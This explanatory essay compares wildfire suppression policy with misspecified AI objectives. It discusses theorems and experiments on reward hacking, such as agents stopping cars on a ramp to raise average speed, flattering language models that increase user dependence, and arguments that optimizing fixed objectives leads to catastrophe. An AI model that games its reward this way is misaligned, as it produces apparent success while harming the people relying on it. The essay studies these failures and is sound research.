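The Oregon search differs from this model in several ways. The timber reward leaves out ecology, yet its best policy lets fires burn much as the politics policy does, because fire on this landscape helps both timber and ecology. Two goals can improve together for a long time before an optimizer has to trade one against the other. The theorem also assumes that the optimizer can reach the best feasible state for its score, but a search over 14 thresholds and two actions can't drive the ecological score to its minimum, even if that would raise the reward.

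The harm from omitting an attribute also depends on how far that attribute can change. A dry forest can hold only so much fuel, so leaving fuel out of the objective does bounded damage to the forest itself. The larger danger is the damage the fuel does to other things the objective omits, such as homes.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps revising the objective can make steady gains, provided that the optimizer wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Fuel seems to build up slowly enough to meet the speed condition. But the person also has to notice the change, and mid-twentieth-century officials were watching burned area, which was falling.

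### Experiments with proxy rewards

The theorem doesn't show how often trained systems run into this problem. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using simulators of road traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose, along with an Atari game. For each, they defined a "true" reward and at least one proxy, with nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true reward. They also varied the agents' capability, mostly by changing the size of the neural network.

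For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents eventually did worse on the true reward. In four of those cases, the drop came suddenly when agents passed a certain size and switched to a different kind of behavior.

In the traffic simulator, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. It was trained on a proxy reward for high average speed, while the true reward favored short commutes. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but commutes got longer because the stopped cars never arrived.

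The pandemic simulator used data from Austin, Texas, and the agent could tighten or loosen social distancing each day. The proxy reward counted health and economic harms but omitted political ones. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed much strain, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues scored this behavior as a failure because strict rules without a visible outbreak may provoke public unrest.

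Many public health officials would call that a success. The glucose result is open to the same objection. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A patient who can't afford insulin may well prefer the cheaper plan, but others would choose the safer one. These two cases show that omitting a cost from the reward changes what the agent does, but whether the change is harmful depends on whether one accepts the researchers' choice of true reward.

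A proxy can also be a poor target even when it correlates with the true reward. In most of the settings, the two were positively correlated, even for agents that ended up doing badly. In the fire record, acres burned could likewise track real losses well from year to year while the policy of minimizing acres burned let fuel build up.

None of the nine proxies limited the period over which rewards count. One limited the reward in space by measuring speed only near the merge. The pandemic runs lasted 200 days. So the experiments support the claim that better optimizers exploit omissions, but they don't test losses that arrive decades later.

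These networks were tiny by current standards. Researchers now use the same simulators mainly to test remedies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a proxy reward using comparisons between outcomes. It generates these comparisons by computer because asking human experts for enough of them would cost too much. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) looks for policies that hold up under a range of possible true rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives each simulator two different true rewards, which is a sensible response to the problem of choosing one. It also distinguishes the detailed reward description a researcher can write from the vaguer one a real stakeholder could be expected to give.

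Other work concerns rewards for a means to an end. In *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes*, McGregor and colleagues retell the computer scientist Andrew Ng's story of a simulated soccer player that earned points for touching the ball, so it stood next to the ball and vibrated. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means can cause this kind of failure. Suppose each trip to a goal earns 100 points and takes 100 steps, an average of 1 point per step. If a proxy reward adds 5 points per step for waiting at a useful stop along the way, the agent scores highest by waiting there forever. Fire agencies reward a means when they count successful initial attacks, which are valuable only for the losses they prevent.

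Language models are a newer case of an objective that covers too short a period. Developers commonly train them on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this rewards whatever pleases the user at the end of a turn and omits what happens over the following weeks, such as regret or progress toward a goal. It cites research in which people readily took a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off for it, and other research in which flattering models made users more dependent. The first of the four premises clearly applies to language models. The evidence for a slow variable that produces rare, very large losses is much thinner and consists largely of press reports about users whose delusions grew over long conversations.

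### Does a flawed objective lead to catastrophe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that if an AI system is capable enough and pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, the result will tend to be catastrophic unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want.

One of their hypothetical examples closely resembles fire suppression. A utility company has an AI agent maintain the software for a power grid and rewards it for keeping the number of outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a very large blackout.

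Marklund and colleagues define a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy that uses no information about the world or about people's preferences, such as a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The second, $\bar V$, which they assume is far lower, is the value people get when a highly capable agent perfectly optimizes a goal unrelated to theirs.

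Their main theorem gives the least information that an objective must carry for the agent to reach the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right), \qquad d(a\|b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The left side is the number of bits that the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the unrelated goal. For each specific outcome, there is some chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. If $p$ is small, the designers must in effect rank a long list of acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

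The theorem follows from its assumptions, so the dispute is about whether they hold.

If the threshold is 0.5, the value of an unrelated goal (with its half standard deviation) is 0.01, and $p$ is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many phone photos. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions of terabytes because they suppose that it takes terabytes to pick out a single safe outcome, which would require safe outcomes to be extremely rare. Safe outcomes may be that rare among all the histories one could write down, since most of those are noise. But no agent could reach most of that noise, and the theorem assumes that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable.

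The main theorem treats the value of each outcome as an independent draw, so an agent that learns one burned town is bad can infer nothing about the next. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Human preferences are far more regular. For example, "fewer homes destroyed is better, other things being equal" takes only a few words to state and applies to every forest. The paper acknowledges this limitation and leaves a fuller treatment of generalization to later work.

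The agent in the theorem knows exactly how its environment works and finds the best available policy. The Oregon search relied on a surrogate and 14 thresholds, and it simulated too few centuries to rank most of its top policies. A future system could come much closer to the theorem's agent. But whatever its reward, an optimizer that can only fight fires or leave them alone could do no more damage than the worst pattern of those two actions.

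The premise of a fixed objective that scores outcomes fits policy simulators well during a search, because the reward is such a score and doesn't change until the search ends. Between searches, people can look at the results and revise the reward. It is less clear that the premise fits deployed AI systems. Developers usually stop training before release, and Marklund and colleagues say it is an open question whether the finished system still behaves as if it were maximizing anything. They also expect better results from an agent that keeps learning what people want than from one whose objective was set in advance.

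In the theorem's setting, random or simple policies are safe, and danger comes from extraordinary competence. Wildfire suppression only partly fits this description. "Put out every fire" is a very simple policy, and no superhuman optimizer chose it, but it still let fuel build up across many dry forests. The harm did depend on ordinary competence, though, since crews first had to become good at putting fires out.

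## Why rare, extreme losses disappear from the calculation

The optimizer estimates a policy's average reward from a limited number of simulated futures, and a rare loss may not occur in any of them. If it doesn't, the loss has no effect on which policy the optimizer selects, even when the reward function counts it and the horizon is long enough to include it.

### Two risks with the same average

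Suppose one policy has a 1-in-10 chance of losing 100 over a simulated century, and another has a 1-in-100 chance of losing 1,000. Both have an expected loss of 10. In a batch of 30 simulated centuries, the size McGregor and colleagues used, the chance of seeing no loss is about 4% ($0.9^{30}$) for the first policy and about 74% ($0.99^{30}$) for the second.

| | 1-in-10 chance of losing 100 | 1-in-100 chance of losing 1,000 |
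|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that 30 runs contain no loss | 4% | 74% |
| Estimated loss if one run in 30 contains it | 3.3 | 33.3 |
| Standard error of a 30-run average | 5.5 | 18.2 |
| Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the loss | 29 | 299 |

Over many batches, the estimates average 10 for both policies. But for the second policy, about three-quarters of batches of 30 give an estimate of 0, and the rest give 33 or more. Simulating 299 centuries on the full Oregon simulator could take nearly 2,100 hours of computing for each policy.

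This can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, suppressing a fire costs 1 now and letting it burn costs 3. Without discounting, either risk raises the expected cost of suppression to 11, so letting the fire burn is better by 8. An optimizer that compares 30-run averages will still pick suppression whenever its batch contains no loss, because suppression then appears to cost 1. A single loss raises the estimate above 3, so the optimizer picks the wrong policy 4% of the time with the more common loss and 74% of the time with the rarer one.

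### How a search favors lucky policies

The problem grows with the number of policies the optimizer tries. Suppose it compares ten equally bad policies, each with the 1-in-100 risk and its own batch of 30 runs. Seven or eight of the batches will typically contain no loss, and the optimizer will almost certainly choose one of those policies. Even with the 1-in-10 risk, there is a 35% chance that at least one batch contains no loss.

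Scoring every policy on the same 30 futures removes this kind of luck, since no policy gets better weather than another. But if none of those futures includes an extreme fire season, the optimizer will favor whichever policy does best without one.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value is worth less, on average, than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will average about 0.85.

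A later blog post with the same title, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse inflates the estimate but doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. In the example with three worthless options, the choice does no harm. Rare losses are more dangerous because they distort some scores much more than others. A policy with no rare losses gets a roughly accurate score, while one with a large, rare loss usually looks better than it is.

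More runs reduce this sampling error, but they don't help if the model is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the outcome improves steadily as the amount of a treatment rises to 99% of the maximum, then drops sharply to zero at 100%. A straight line fitted to evenly spread data is accurate almost everywhere, but an optimizer using it chooses the full amount, where the line predicts nearly the best possible outcome and the true outcome is zero.

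They also built a simulation of assigning refugees to cities in which no assignment could raise employment above what random placement achieved. A standard method still estimated employment gains of about 60%. They reviewed 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that used data to improve decisions. In 35 of them, the researchers judged the chosen policy with exactly the same model they had used to choose it.

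### Assigning crews to fires

Boussioux and colleagues, whose work Bastani and colleagues don't discuss, also judge their firefighting plans with the fire model that produced them. Their program decides which fires each "hotshot" crew, a highly trained team of about 18 to 25 firefighters, should work on over 14 days. The crews have 112 bases across the contiguous United States, and the program accounts for their travel time and required rest. It tries to minimize the total area burned by the end of the 14 days, and its objective includes no cost for travel or firefighting.

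To make a plan, the program needs to know how much an extra crew slows a fire. Past records are misleading because dispatchers send more crews to more dangerous fires. A simple regression on those records finds that extra crews make fires grow faster. The researchers correct for this with *double machine learning*:

1. One model predicts how much a fire will grow by the next day from its size, recent growth, weather, fuel and terrain.
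2. Another model uses the same information to predict how many crews dispatchers would normally send.
3. A final model relates the errors of the first prediction to the errors of the second. It estimates whether fires that got more crews than usual for their type also grew less than usual.

The predicted growth of fire $i$ with $x$ crews is then

$$\hat\mu_i(x) = \hat g(X_i) + \hat f\big(x - \hat m(X_i),\, X_i\big)$$

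where $X_i$ is the information about the fire, $\hat g$ is the growth expected under normal dispatching, $\hat m$ is the normal number of crews, and $\hat f$ is the effect of sending more or fewer than that.

The resulting curve slopes down, with each extra crew helping less than the one before. The researchers built in part of that shape by requiring that extra crews never increase predicted growth. They also combined four versions of the model and, for each fire, usually averaged only the versions that showed some effect of crews. The most detailed version showed practically no effect for 38% of fires, which they treat as a technical failure to detect the signal. In tests on held-back fires from 2023 and 2024, that version explained about 29% of the variation in daily growth. The researchers acknowledge that factors missing from the records could still bias the estimated effect of crews.

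They then compared the optimized plans with four simpler rules on fires from the summers of 2023 and 2024. The table shows the predicted acres saved, relative to sending no crews, when each region uses only its own crews.

| Rule for assigning crews | Acres saved, 2023 | Acres saved, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 42,569 (1.2%) | 52,709 (0.6%) |
| Largest fires first | 51,894 (1.5%) | 55,011 (0.6%) |
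| Nearest fires first | 64,572 (1.9%) | 87,486 (1.0%) |
| Greatest predicted effect by the next day | 71,620 (2.1%) | 98,515 (1.1%) |
| Optimized plan | 148,185 (4.3%) | 183,924 (2.1%) |

The optimized plans saved 332,109 acres over the two summers, about twice as many as the best simple rule. Letting regions share crews saved another 47,982 acres. But even the best plan reduced the burned area in this model by only a few percent.

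The real gain would probably be smaller, because the optimizer was given advance information about where and when every fire would start and how the weather would develop. The researchers describe the test as a best case and intend managers to rerun the program as new information arrives. The optimized plan also did at least as well as every simple rule in all 94 regional tests. This shows that the program works as designed, but it is weak evidence about real fires, because the optimizer maximized the same score that the researchers used to compare the plans.

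### The fire-days that the model leaves out

Before fitting the model, Boussioux and colleagues removed every daily record in which a fire grew by more than 4,000 acres, the 85th percentile of daily growth. They did this to limit the influence of reporting errors and extreme events and to focus on the conditions behind most dispatch decisions. They say readers should interpret the result in that setting, "as opposed to a model of tail fire behavior".

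The objective counts the acres that burn on an extreme day, and such a day can easily fall within the 14-day horizon, but the fire model's training data doesn't include one. The model makes predictions by combining patterns from past records, so it is unlikely to predict growth far above the largest amount in those records. In 2018, California's Camp Fire burned more than 52,000 acres on its first day, which would have taken 13 days at 4,000 acres a day.

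Extreme days account for much of the total damage. In *The fastest-growing and most destructive fires in the US (2001 to 2020)*, Balch, Iglesias and colleagues (2024) used almost the same threshold as Boussioux and colleagues. Fires that grew by more than about 4,000 acres on at least one day were 2.7% of all fires but accounted for 60% of the burned area, 78% of the structures destroyed and 61% of suppression spending. These shares cover each fire's whole duration, including slower days that Boussioux and colleagues would have kept.

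*Extreme fire spread events and area burned under recent and future climate* (Coop, Parks and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the western United States between 2002 and 2020, the 16% of fire-days with the most growth accounted for 70% of the area burned, and the top 1% accounted for 20%. The paper's data and threshold differ from those of Boussioux and colleagues, so the figures don't apply exactly. Still, removing the top 15% of fire-days probably removes most of the burned area from the training data.

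Building losses are even more concentrated. According to *Rare and highly destructive wildfires drive human migration in the U.S.*, about 84% of the US wildfires reported between 1999 and 2020 damaged no structures. The ten most destructive fires caused 39.5% of all structure loss, and the Camp Fire alone caused 17.2%. Even a sample of thousands of fires would understate the total by about a sixth if it missed the Camp Fire.

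Leaving out extreme fires can also make firefighting look more effective than it is. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold* examined fire lines, the barriers crews use to stop a fire from spreading, in and around the southern Rocky Mountains. Among 32 fires smaller than 100,000 acres, 18% of the lines failed. Including the four largest fires, which burned 84% of the total area, raised the failure rate to 35%. Based on the study's counts, 43% of the lines on those four fires failed.

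It is less clear how the missing days affect the crew plans. Crews can do little while a fire is spreading by tens of thousands of acres a day, so the model may overestimate their effect. But it greatly undervalues stopping a small fire just before such a day. Balch and colleagues found that 83% of fires had their fastest day within the first five, so a plan that gives too little weight to early work could miss the best chance to prevent a disaster.

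### A dispatch tool is not a burn policy

The best defense of the model is that it is meant only to help assign crews, not to decide which fires should burn. On most days, a dispatcher has to choose which of several growing fires gets the next crew, and a model of ordinary days can help with that. During the fastest fires, firefighters often have to concentrate on evacuating people, so a better assignment of hotshot crews may change little.

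Its data also come mainly from fires that have become significant incidents. *All-hazards dataset mined from the US National Incident Management System 1999–2014* found that reports of this kind covered only about 2% of wildfires but about 80% of the acres burned. The program therefore covers few of the many small, mild fires that crews put out within hours, which are the main source of suppression bias.

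A better dispatch tool could still raise the share of mild fires that crews extinguish. Crews have more effect on slower fires, so a plan that maximizes acres saved may favor those fires. Crews that finish sooner can also attack new fires elsewhere. The objective counts every burned acre as a loss, even though the records include fires that managers chose only to monitor or confine. Unless someone excludes those fires or changes the objective, the program could send crews to put out a fire that managers want to keep burning. Boussioux and colleagues say users can substitute other objectives, such as protecting sensitive habitat.

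The extra harm would probably be small where agencies already put out nearly every fire. In the made-up forest described earlier, extinguishing 98% of mild fires instead of 95% increases the severe share of the burned land only from 48% to about 49%. The same tool could do more harm where agencies still let many fires burn, because they have more mild fires left to put out.

The program's results also suggest a modest effect. The optimized plans saved about 81,000 more acres per summer than the best simple rule. Even if all of that land would have burned mildly, the lost fuel reduction would equal only about 2.5% of the 3.3 million acres of fuel treatment that Schultz reported for 2025. But the loss would recur every year, while the burned area that the program is designed to minimize would go down.

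Retraining wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. If fires became more extreme and the researchers kept the 4,000-acre cutoff, they would remove more of the new evidence at each update.

### Weather that isn't in the record

The Oregon simulator creates future weather by resampling, which means drawing repeatedly from past observations at a nearby weather station. So however many centuries it simulates, it never produces a day hotter, drier or windier than the station has recorded.

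Houtman and colleagues ran the simulator with 25 years of weather, from 1985 to 2009. The chance that 25 years contain no 1-in-100-year fire season is $0.99^{25}$, or about 78%. If the record lacks such a season, no simulated century will have one. If the record includes one, the simulator will repeat it about once every 25 years, which is four times too often, and running more simulations won't correct either error.

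Resampling keeps heat, wind and dryness together as they occurred, which is hard to do with invented weather. Although it limits the simulator to recorded weather, a simulated fire can still be larger than any recorded one, because the simulator can put the worst recorded season on a landscape with more fuel than the real forest had at the time.

That limit matters more as the climate warms. For each fire, Coop and colleagues counted the days on which it grew by more than about 2,700 acres. The total for the western United States was 441 in 2020, compared with an average of 168 a year from 2002 to 2019. A simulator that draws only on years before 2010 includes no year like 2020. The researchers' statistical model predicts an average of 129 such days a year in the climate of 1986–2015 and 343 in a world 2°C warmer than before industrialization, with 815 in the worst year of that warmer climate.

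These projections are rough. The model uses only heat and dryness, doesn't account for land that has already burned, and predicted only 324 such days for 2020. But the direction of the change is clear enough to make an unadjusted historical record a poor guide to the next century. Modelers can shift the recorded weather to match projected warming. The 2°C scenario does this by adding projected changes in average conditions and year-to-year variation to past measurements. The extremes then depend on the climate projections, which have their own errors.

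### Measuring the tail

An average can't distinguish the two risks at the start of this section, since both have an expected loss of 10. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) can. It is the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. For a loss $L$ and a share $\alpha$, one definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - c,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

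The value of $c$ that gives the minimum marks where the tail begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond that point.

For the 1-in-10 chance of losing 100, every outcome in the worst 1% is a loss of 100, so the CVaR is 100. For the 1-in-100 chance of losing 1,000, every outcome in the worst 1% is a loss of 1,000, so the CVaR is 1,000. The CVaR depends heavily on how much of the tail is included.

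| Outcomes included | 1-in-10 chance of losing 100 | 1-in-100 chance of losing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Worst 5% | 100 | 200 |
| Worst 10% | 100 | 100 |
| All | 10 | 10 |

In the worst 5% of outcomes, a fifth lose 1,000 and the rest lose nothing, so the average loss is 200. In the worst 10%, the two risks have the same average loss again. An agency that uses CVaR therefore has to decide for itself which losses are rare enough to deserve special attention.

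Judging a policy by its average loss is most reasonable when a government manages hundreds of forests whose losses are independent. It can then absorb a large loss in one forest, and its losses over time will be close to the average. But extreme fire weather often affects many forests in the same season, as it did in 2020, so large losses occur together and crews run short everywhere at once. Mild years also can't make up for the deaths of people killed in a fire.

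Using CVaR doesn't automatically favor letting fires burn, since managed fires that escape have a tail of their own.

CVaR also has to be estimated from simulations, and the worst 1% of 30 runs is less than one run. The natural estimate is then the largest loss in the batch, which is zero 74% of the time for the 1-in-100 risk. With 1,000 runs, the worst 1% contains ten runs, and the chance of missing the loss altogether falls below 1 in 20,000. But if all the runs draw their weather from the same 25 years, the estimate still leaves out any season worse than the worst of the 25.

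## Why a short-sighted policy is hard to reverse

The last of the four premises in the case against a suppression-style objective is lock-in, which means that a policy's own effects make it harder to change. A manager who inherits an overgrown forest may agree that earlier managers should have let more fires burn, and may still be right to fight the next one.

### When a patient planner gives up on burning

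In the worked example, letting a fire burn costs 2 more than suppressing it but avoids an expected loss of 10 in thirty years. At a 4% discount rate, avoiding that loss is worth 3.08 today.

Now suppose earlier managers suppressed every fire, and each year without fire adds 0.1 to the present cost of letting one burn. Whenever the decision comes up, the later loss is still 10 and still thirty years away. After $n$ years, burning is the better choice only if

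$$2 + 0.1\,n < 3.08$$

which stops being true after about 11 years. By then suppression costs 4.08 in total and burning costs 4.10, although burning would have cost only 3 at the start. The planner who now suppresses is choosing correctly between two options that are both worse than the one the earlier managers passed up. Even a planner who didn't discount at all would switch after 80 years.

Lock-in happens only if the present cost of burning grows faster than the discounted future loss for long enough to catch up with it. That isn't guaranteed, because fuel that makes today's fire more dangerous usually makes later fires worse too. If the expected loss grew by about 0.32 a year, its discounted value would grow by 0.1 a year and the planner would never switch. The planner also wouldn't switch if the loss had a fixed date, because its discounted value would start at 0.12 and rise by 4% a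 year as the date approached.

Real forests vary in how much a long delay adds to the harm done by burning. In Illilouette Creek Basin, the first large managed fire was mostly mild, so the delay had probably added little.

The benefit of letting fires burn also depends on which fires managers are willing to leave alone. Miller (2013), in *Consequences of alternative response strategies to wildland fires*, simulated what would have happened if crews had not put out certain fires in and around Montana's Bob Marshall Wilderness in 2007 and 2008. Fires that started near the wilderness boundary would have done the most to lower the chance of later fires escaping, because they would have cleared fuel there. But they were also the most likely to escape, and managers there were more willing to let a fire burn the farther it was from the boundary.

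### Who pays for suppression

In 1908 Congress gave the Forest Service unusual freedom to spend on fires by letting it draw on any of its appropriations in an emergency. The provision is still in force in the U.S. Code as *Advances of public moneys to Forest Service for fighting forest fires*. According to Donovan and Brown, in *An Alternative Incentive Structure for Wildfire Management on National Forest Land*, the agency has been able to overspend on suppression since 1908, and Congress has usually covered the deficit at the end of the season.

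The Cato Institute gives a different account of the later history, in which Congress withdrew this "blank check" in about 1978 and gave the agency a fixed yearly amount. Costs then fell for about a decade, until the severe fires of 1987 and 1988 forced the agency to borrow heavily. The two accounts are compatible if Congress stopped promising a refund but let the agency keep borrowing. The fall in costs suggests that a fixed budget restrains spending, but the Forest Service also abandoned the 10 a.m. rule in 1978, which could also have reduced costs.

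Donovan and Brown wrote in 2005 that a manager under this system was in effect solving the problem

$$\max_S \; \mathbb{E}\big[U(D(S),\, F(S))\big]$$

where $S$ is suppression spending, $D$ is the damage the fire does, $F$ is firefighter safety and $U$ is the manager's satisfaction with the result. Neither the bill nor the benefits of fire appear in the formula. The manager keeps adding crews and aircraft until the extra danger to firefighters outweighs the damage prevented. Money saved on one fire can't pay for thinning, so the manager gains nothing by saving it. Managers planning the response to an escaped fire also had instructions at the time not to consider its benefits. The formula is close to a textbook suppression-style objective, though Donovan and Brown stress that real managers don't ignore costs entirely.

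Some evidence suggests that managers behave this way. *Negative consequences of positive feedbacks in US wildfire management* (Calkin, Thompson and Finney, 2015) cites a survey in which federal managers tended to choose the more expensive strategy even after researchers accounted for the risk to homes, ecological values and firefighters. It also cites a study that found higher costs per acre where a fire got more media coverage or the local member of Congress had more seniority.

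Open-ended funding explains why an agency would suppress wildfires too much from the start. It helps lock in that policy only if the cost of suppression makes the alternatives harder to afford later.

### Suppression bills that crowded out other work

For about two decades, rising fire costs took money from the U.S. Forest Service's other work. The service's report *The Rising Cost of Fire Operations* says that fire accounted for 16% of the agency's budget in 1995 and more than half in 2015. The total budget didn't keep pace. Calkin and colleagues report cuts of 22% to vegetation and watershed management, 46% to roads and 95% to deferred maintenance. USDA reports that the agency's fire staff more than doubled between 1998 and 2015, while the rest of its workforce shrank from about 18,000 people to under 11,000.

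When suppression money ran out mid-season, the agency took funds from other programs, a practice known as "fire borrowing". Thompson, Calkin and colleagues report in *A Risk-Based Approach to Wildland Fire Budgetary Planning* that the agency moved more than $2.3 billion this way between 2002 and 2009 and that only $1.85 billion was returned. The budget formula shifted money more gradually. Each year's suppression budget followed the average cost of the previous ten years, so an expensive season raised later suppression budgets and left less for everything else, including the thinning and burning that might have made future seasons cheaper.

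The shift of money to suppression is well documented, but its effect on the forest is harder to establish. The 22% cut covers more than fuel work, so some of that money would never have gone into reducing fuel. Drought and new houses also raised suppression costs.

Congress changed the system in a 2018 deal that took effect in fiscal year 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding for Wildfire Management* (2025) explains that the ordinary suppression budget is now frozen at the ten-year average reported in 2015, which is $1.011 billion for the Forest Service and $383.7 million for the Interior Department. Once Congress provides those amounts, it can add money from a reserve that doesn't compete with other programs for funding. The reserve was $2.75 billion in 2025, and Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Passes FY2026 Wildfire Funding Bill* puts it at $2.85 billion for 2026. A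 bad season therefore no longer shrinks the following year's budget for other work.

That protection runs out after fiscal year 2027, and lawmakers had not agreed on an extension as of January, according to *Forest Service nears a return to 'fire borrowing' unless Congress acts* (Heller, 2026).

The deal also did little to pay for fuel work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two departments received about $4.14 billion for suppression in fiscal year 2025 and about $649 million for their main fuel-reduction programs. Other accounts also pay for some fuel work. About 40% of the fuel money came from the 2021 infrastructure law. The Department of the Interior's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that law's yearly contribution to the department's fire account dropping from $262.6 million to zero in 2027. The reserve still pays for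 suppression from a national account, so local managers have no more reason to economize than before.

### Blame for fires that managers allow to spread

*Letting wildfires burn*, a thesis on the Deschutes forest, gives legal liability as one reason managers overlook the option of letting a fire burn. An officer who could have suppressed a fire but let it spread can be held liable for the property and lives it destroys. Thompson and colleagues cite interviews indicating that the prospect of civil or criminal liability led managers to call for more crews and aircraft. They also cite a survey in which Forest Service line officers ranked innovation and risk-taking among the traits the agency rewarded least.

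The fear of legal liability may be larger than the risk. In most civil suits over a federal employee's decisions at work, the government replaces the employee as the defendant. Employees have less protection from criminal charges. In October 2022, a sheriff in eastern Oregon arrested the Forest Service employee in charge of a prescribed burn after it spread onto a private ranch.

Interviews and surveys show that managers worry about liability, but they don't measure how many more fires managers fight because of it. The claim that this worry makes suppression harder to reverse is therefore an inference. Even if the law stays the same for decades, the expected penalty for letting a fire burn can rise, because heavier fuel makes the fire more likely to escape and there are more houses it could reach.

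A single escaped burn can also change an institution. In 2012 a prescribed burn by the Colorado State Forest Service escaped, killed three people and destroyed 23 homes. According to Calkin and colleagues, the state then moved responsibility for wildfires to its Department of Public Safety, put new restrictions on prescribed burning and approved a fleet of firefighting aircraft. Several far more destructive wildfires in Colorado around that time also led to demands for more suppression.

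### Houses built under protection

A house near a forest increases the immediate damage from letting a fire burn, and the house is still there when the policy changes. In 2000, 12.5 million US homes stood among or beside flammable vegetation, 52% more than in 1970 (Olmstead, Kousky and Sedjo, 2012, *Wildland Fire Suppression and Land Development in the Wildland/Urban Interface*). Most of that growth probably has little to do with fire policy, since people move to such places for the scenery, the space and the price of land.

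After the 1988 Yellowstone fires, federal agencies in the West went back to fighting nearly every fire for a few years. Olmstead and colleagues used this change to isolate the effect of suppression on development. They divided 1973 to 2000 into four periods and used satellite-era land-cover records for blocks of land ten kilometers square to compare how much forest, grassland and shrubland turned into developed land near federal land and farther away. Near federal land, this conversion was 32–44% lower in the periods when agencies let some fires burn than in the period of full suppression. In the Southeast, where the policy hadn't changed, they found no significant effect.

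The result is less certain than those percentages make it seem. *Induced development in risky locations* (Kousky and Olmstead, 2012), a draft that includes the full models, shows that the 32% estimate is only weakly significant and that the effect is not significant in several other models. The estimate amounts to about 11 acres in a block of 24,700. It also depends on a single period of full suppression, from 1986 to 1992, so anything else that encouraged building near western federal land in those years would look like an effect of suppression. Fear of fire after Yellowstone can't explain the finding, however, because it should have discouraged building.

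The size of the subsidy is better established than its effect on building. Baylis and Boomhower (2023), in *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States*, estimated how much more agencies spend on fires that start near homes, and used this to calculate the expected future cost of protecting each home in the West, which can exceed 20% of the home's value. The earlier version, Baylis and Boomhower (2019), in *Moral Hazard, Wildfires, and the Economic Incidence of Natural Disasters*, found that protecting homes accounts for most firefighting spending. Protecting several hundred homes costs little more than protecting a few dozen, so the subsidy per home is largest where houses are scattered.

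Federal and state governments pay much of this cost, while local governments decide where people may build. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when someone else pays for the consequences. Baylis and Boomhower did not directly measure how much extra building this causes, partly because they thought past changes in fire policy offered little reliable evidence. The Yellowstone comparison relies on such a change, so it warrants caution.

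The condition for lock-in is most likely to hold near new housing, where each house adds to the immediate damage an escaped fire would cause, and least likely to hold in remote wilderness, where only the fuel changes.

### Places that did reverse course

Forest managers in the Southeast adopted the 10 a.m. policy with the rest of the country in the 1930s. Olmstead and colleagues recount that fuel built up quickly in the southern pine forests and led to a series of catastrophic fires. In 1943 the region's managers broke with the national policy and returned to controlled burning. Fast regrowth probably helped them change course, because the delayed losses arrived within about a decade, while many of the people who had adopted the policy were still there.

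Burning can reinforce itself just as suppression does. Calkin and colleagues report that between 2007 and 2012, the southeastern national forests made up 10% of Forest Service land and had almost 70% of the agency's prescribed burning, but accounted for only 6% of its spending on large fires. A wetter climate must explain part of that low spending. In several western wilderness areas, old burns now slow new fires, which makes it safer to let the next one burn. Calkin and colleagues add that nobody has shown this on a large scale outside big wilderness areas.

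So a short-sighted policy can be reversed, but how hard that is depends on cost and timing. In the West, though, the damage took much longer to appear. Calkin and colleagues draw on a study of Portugal to explain why agencies in both Portugal and the United States seldom change on their own: managers are judged on short-term results, nobody gets credit for a fire that didn't happen, and firefighting organizations have a financial interest in the existing policy.

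### What an AI system could add

The idea that AI would tighten this lock-in is mostly inference, but it rests on documented features of fire records and fire agencies.

A model that learns from past fires needs examples of fires that nobody fought, but few exist. Because of suppression bias, most large recorded fires burned in extreme weather, so a model fitted to those records could easily overestimate how far a fire would spread if managers left it alone on a mild day. The best examples come from wilderness. In 2007, managers in the Selway-Bitterroot Wilderness of Idaho and Montana let 49 fires burn and suppressed 13, by Miller's count. But those fires burned far from most houses, so a model would have to extrapolate from them to forests near towns.

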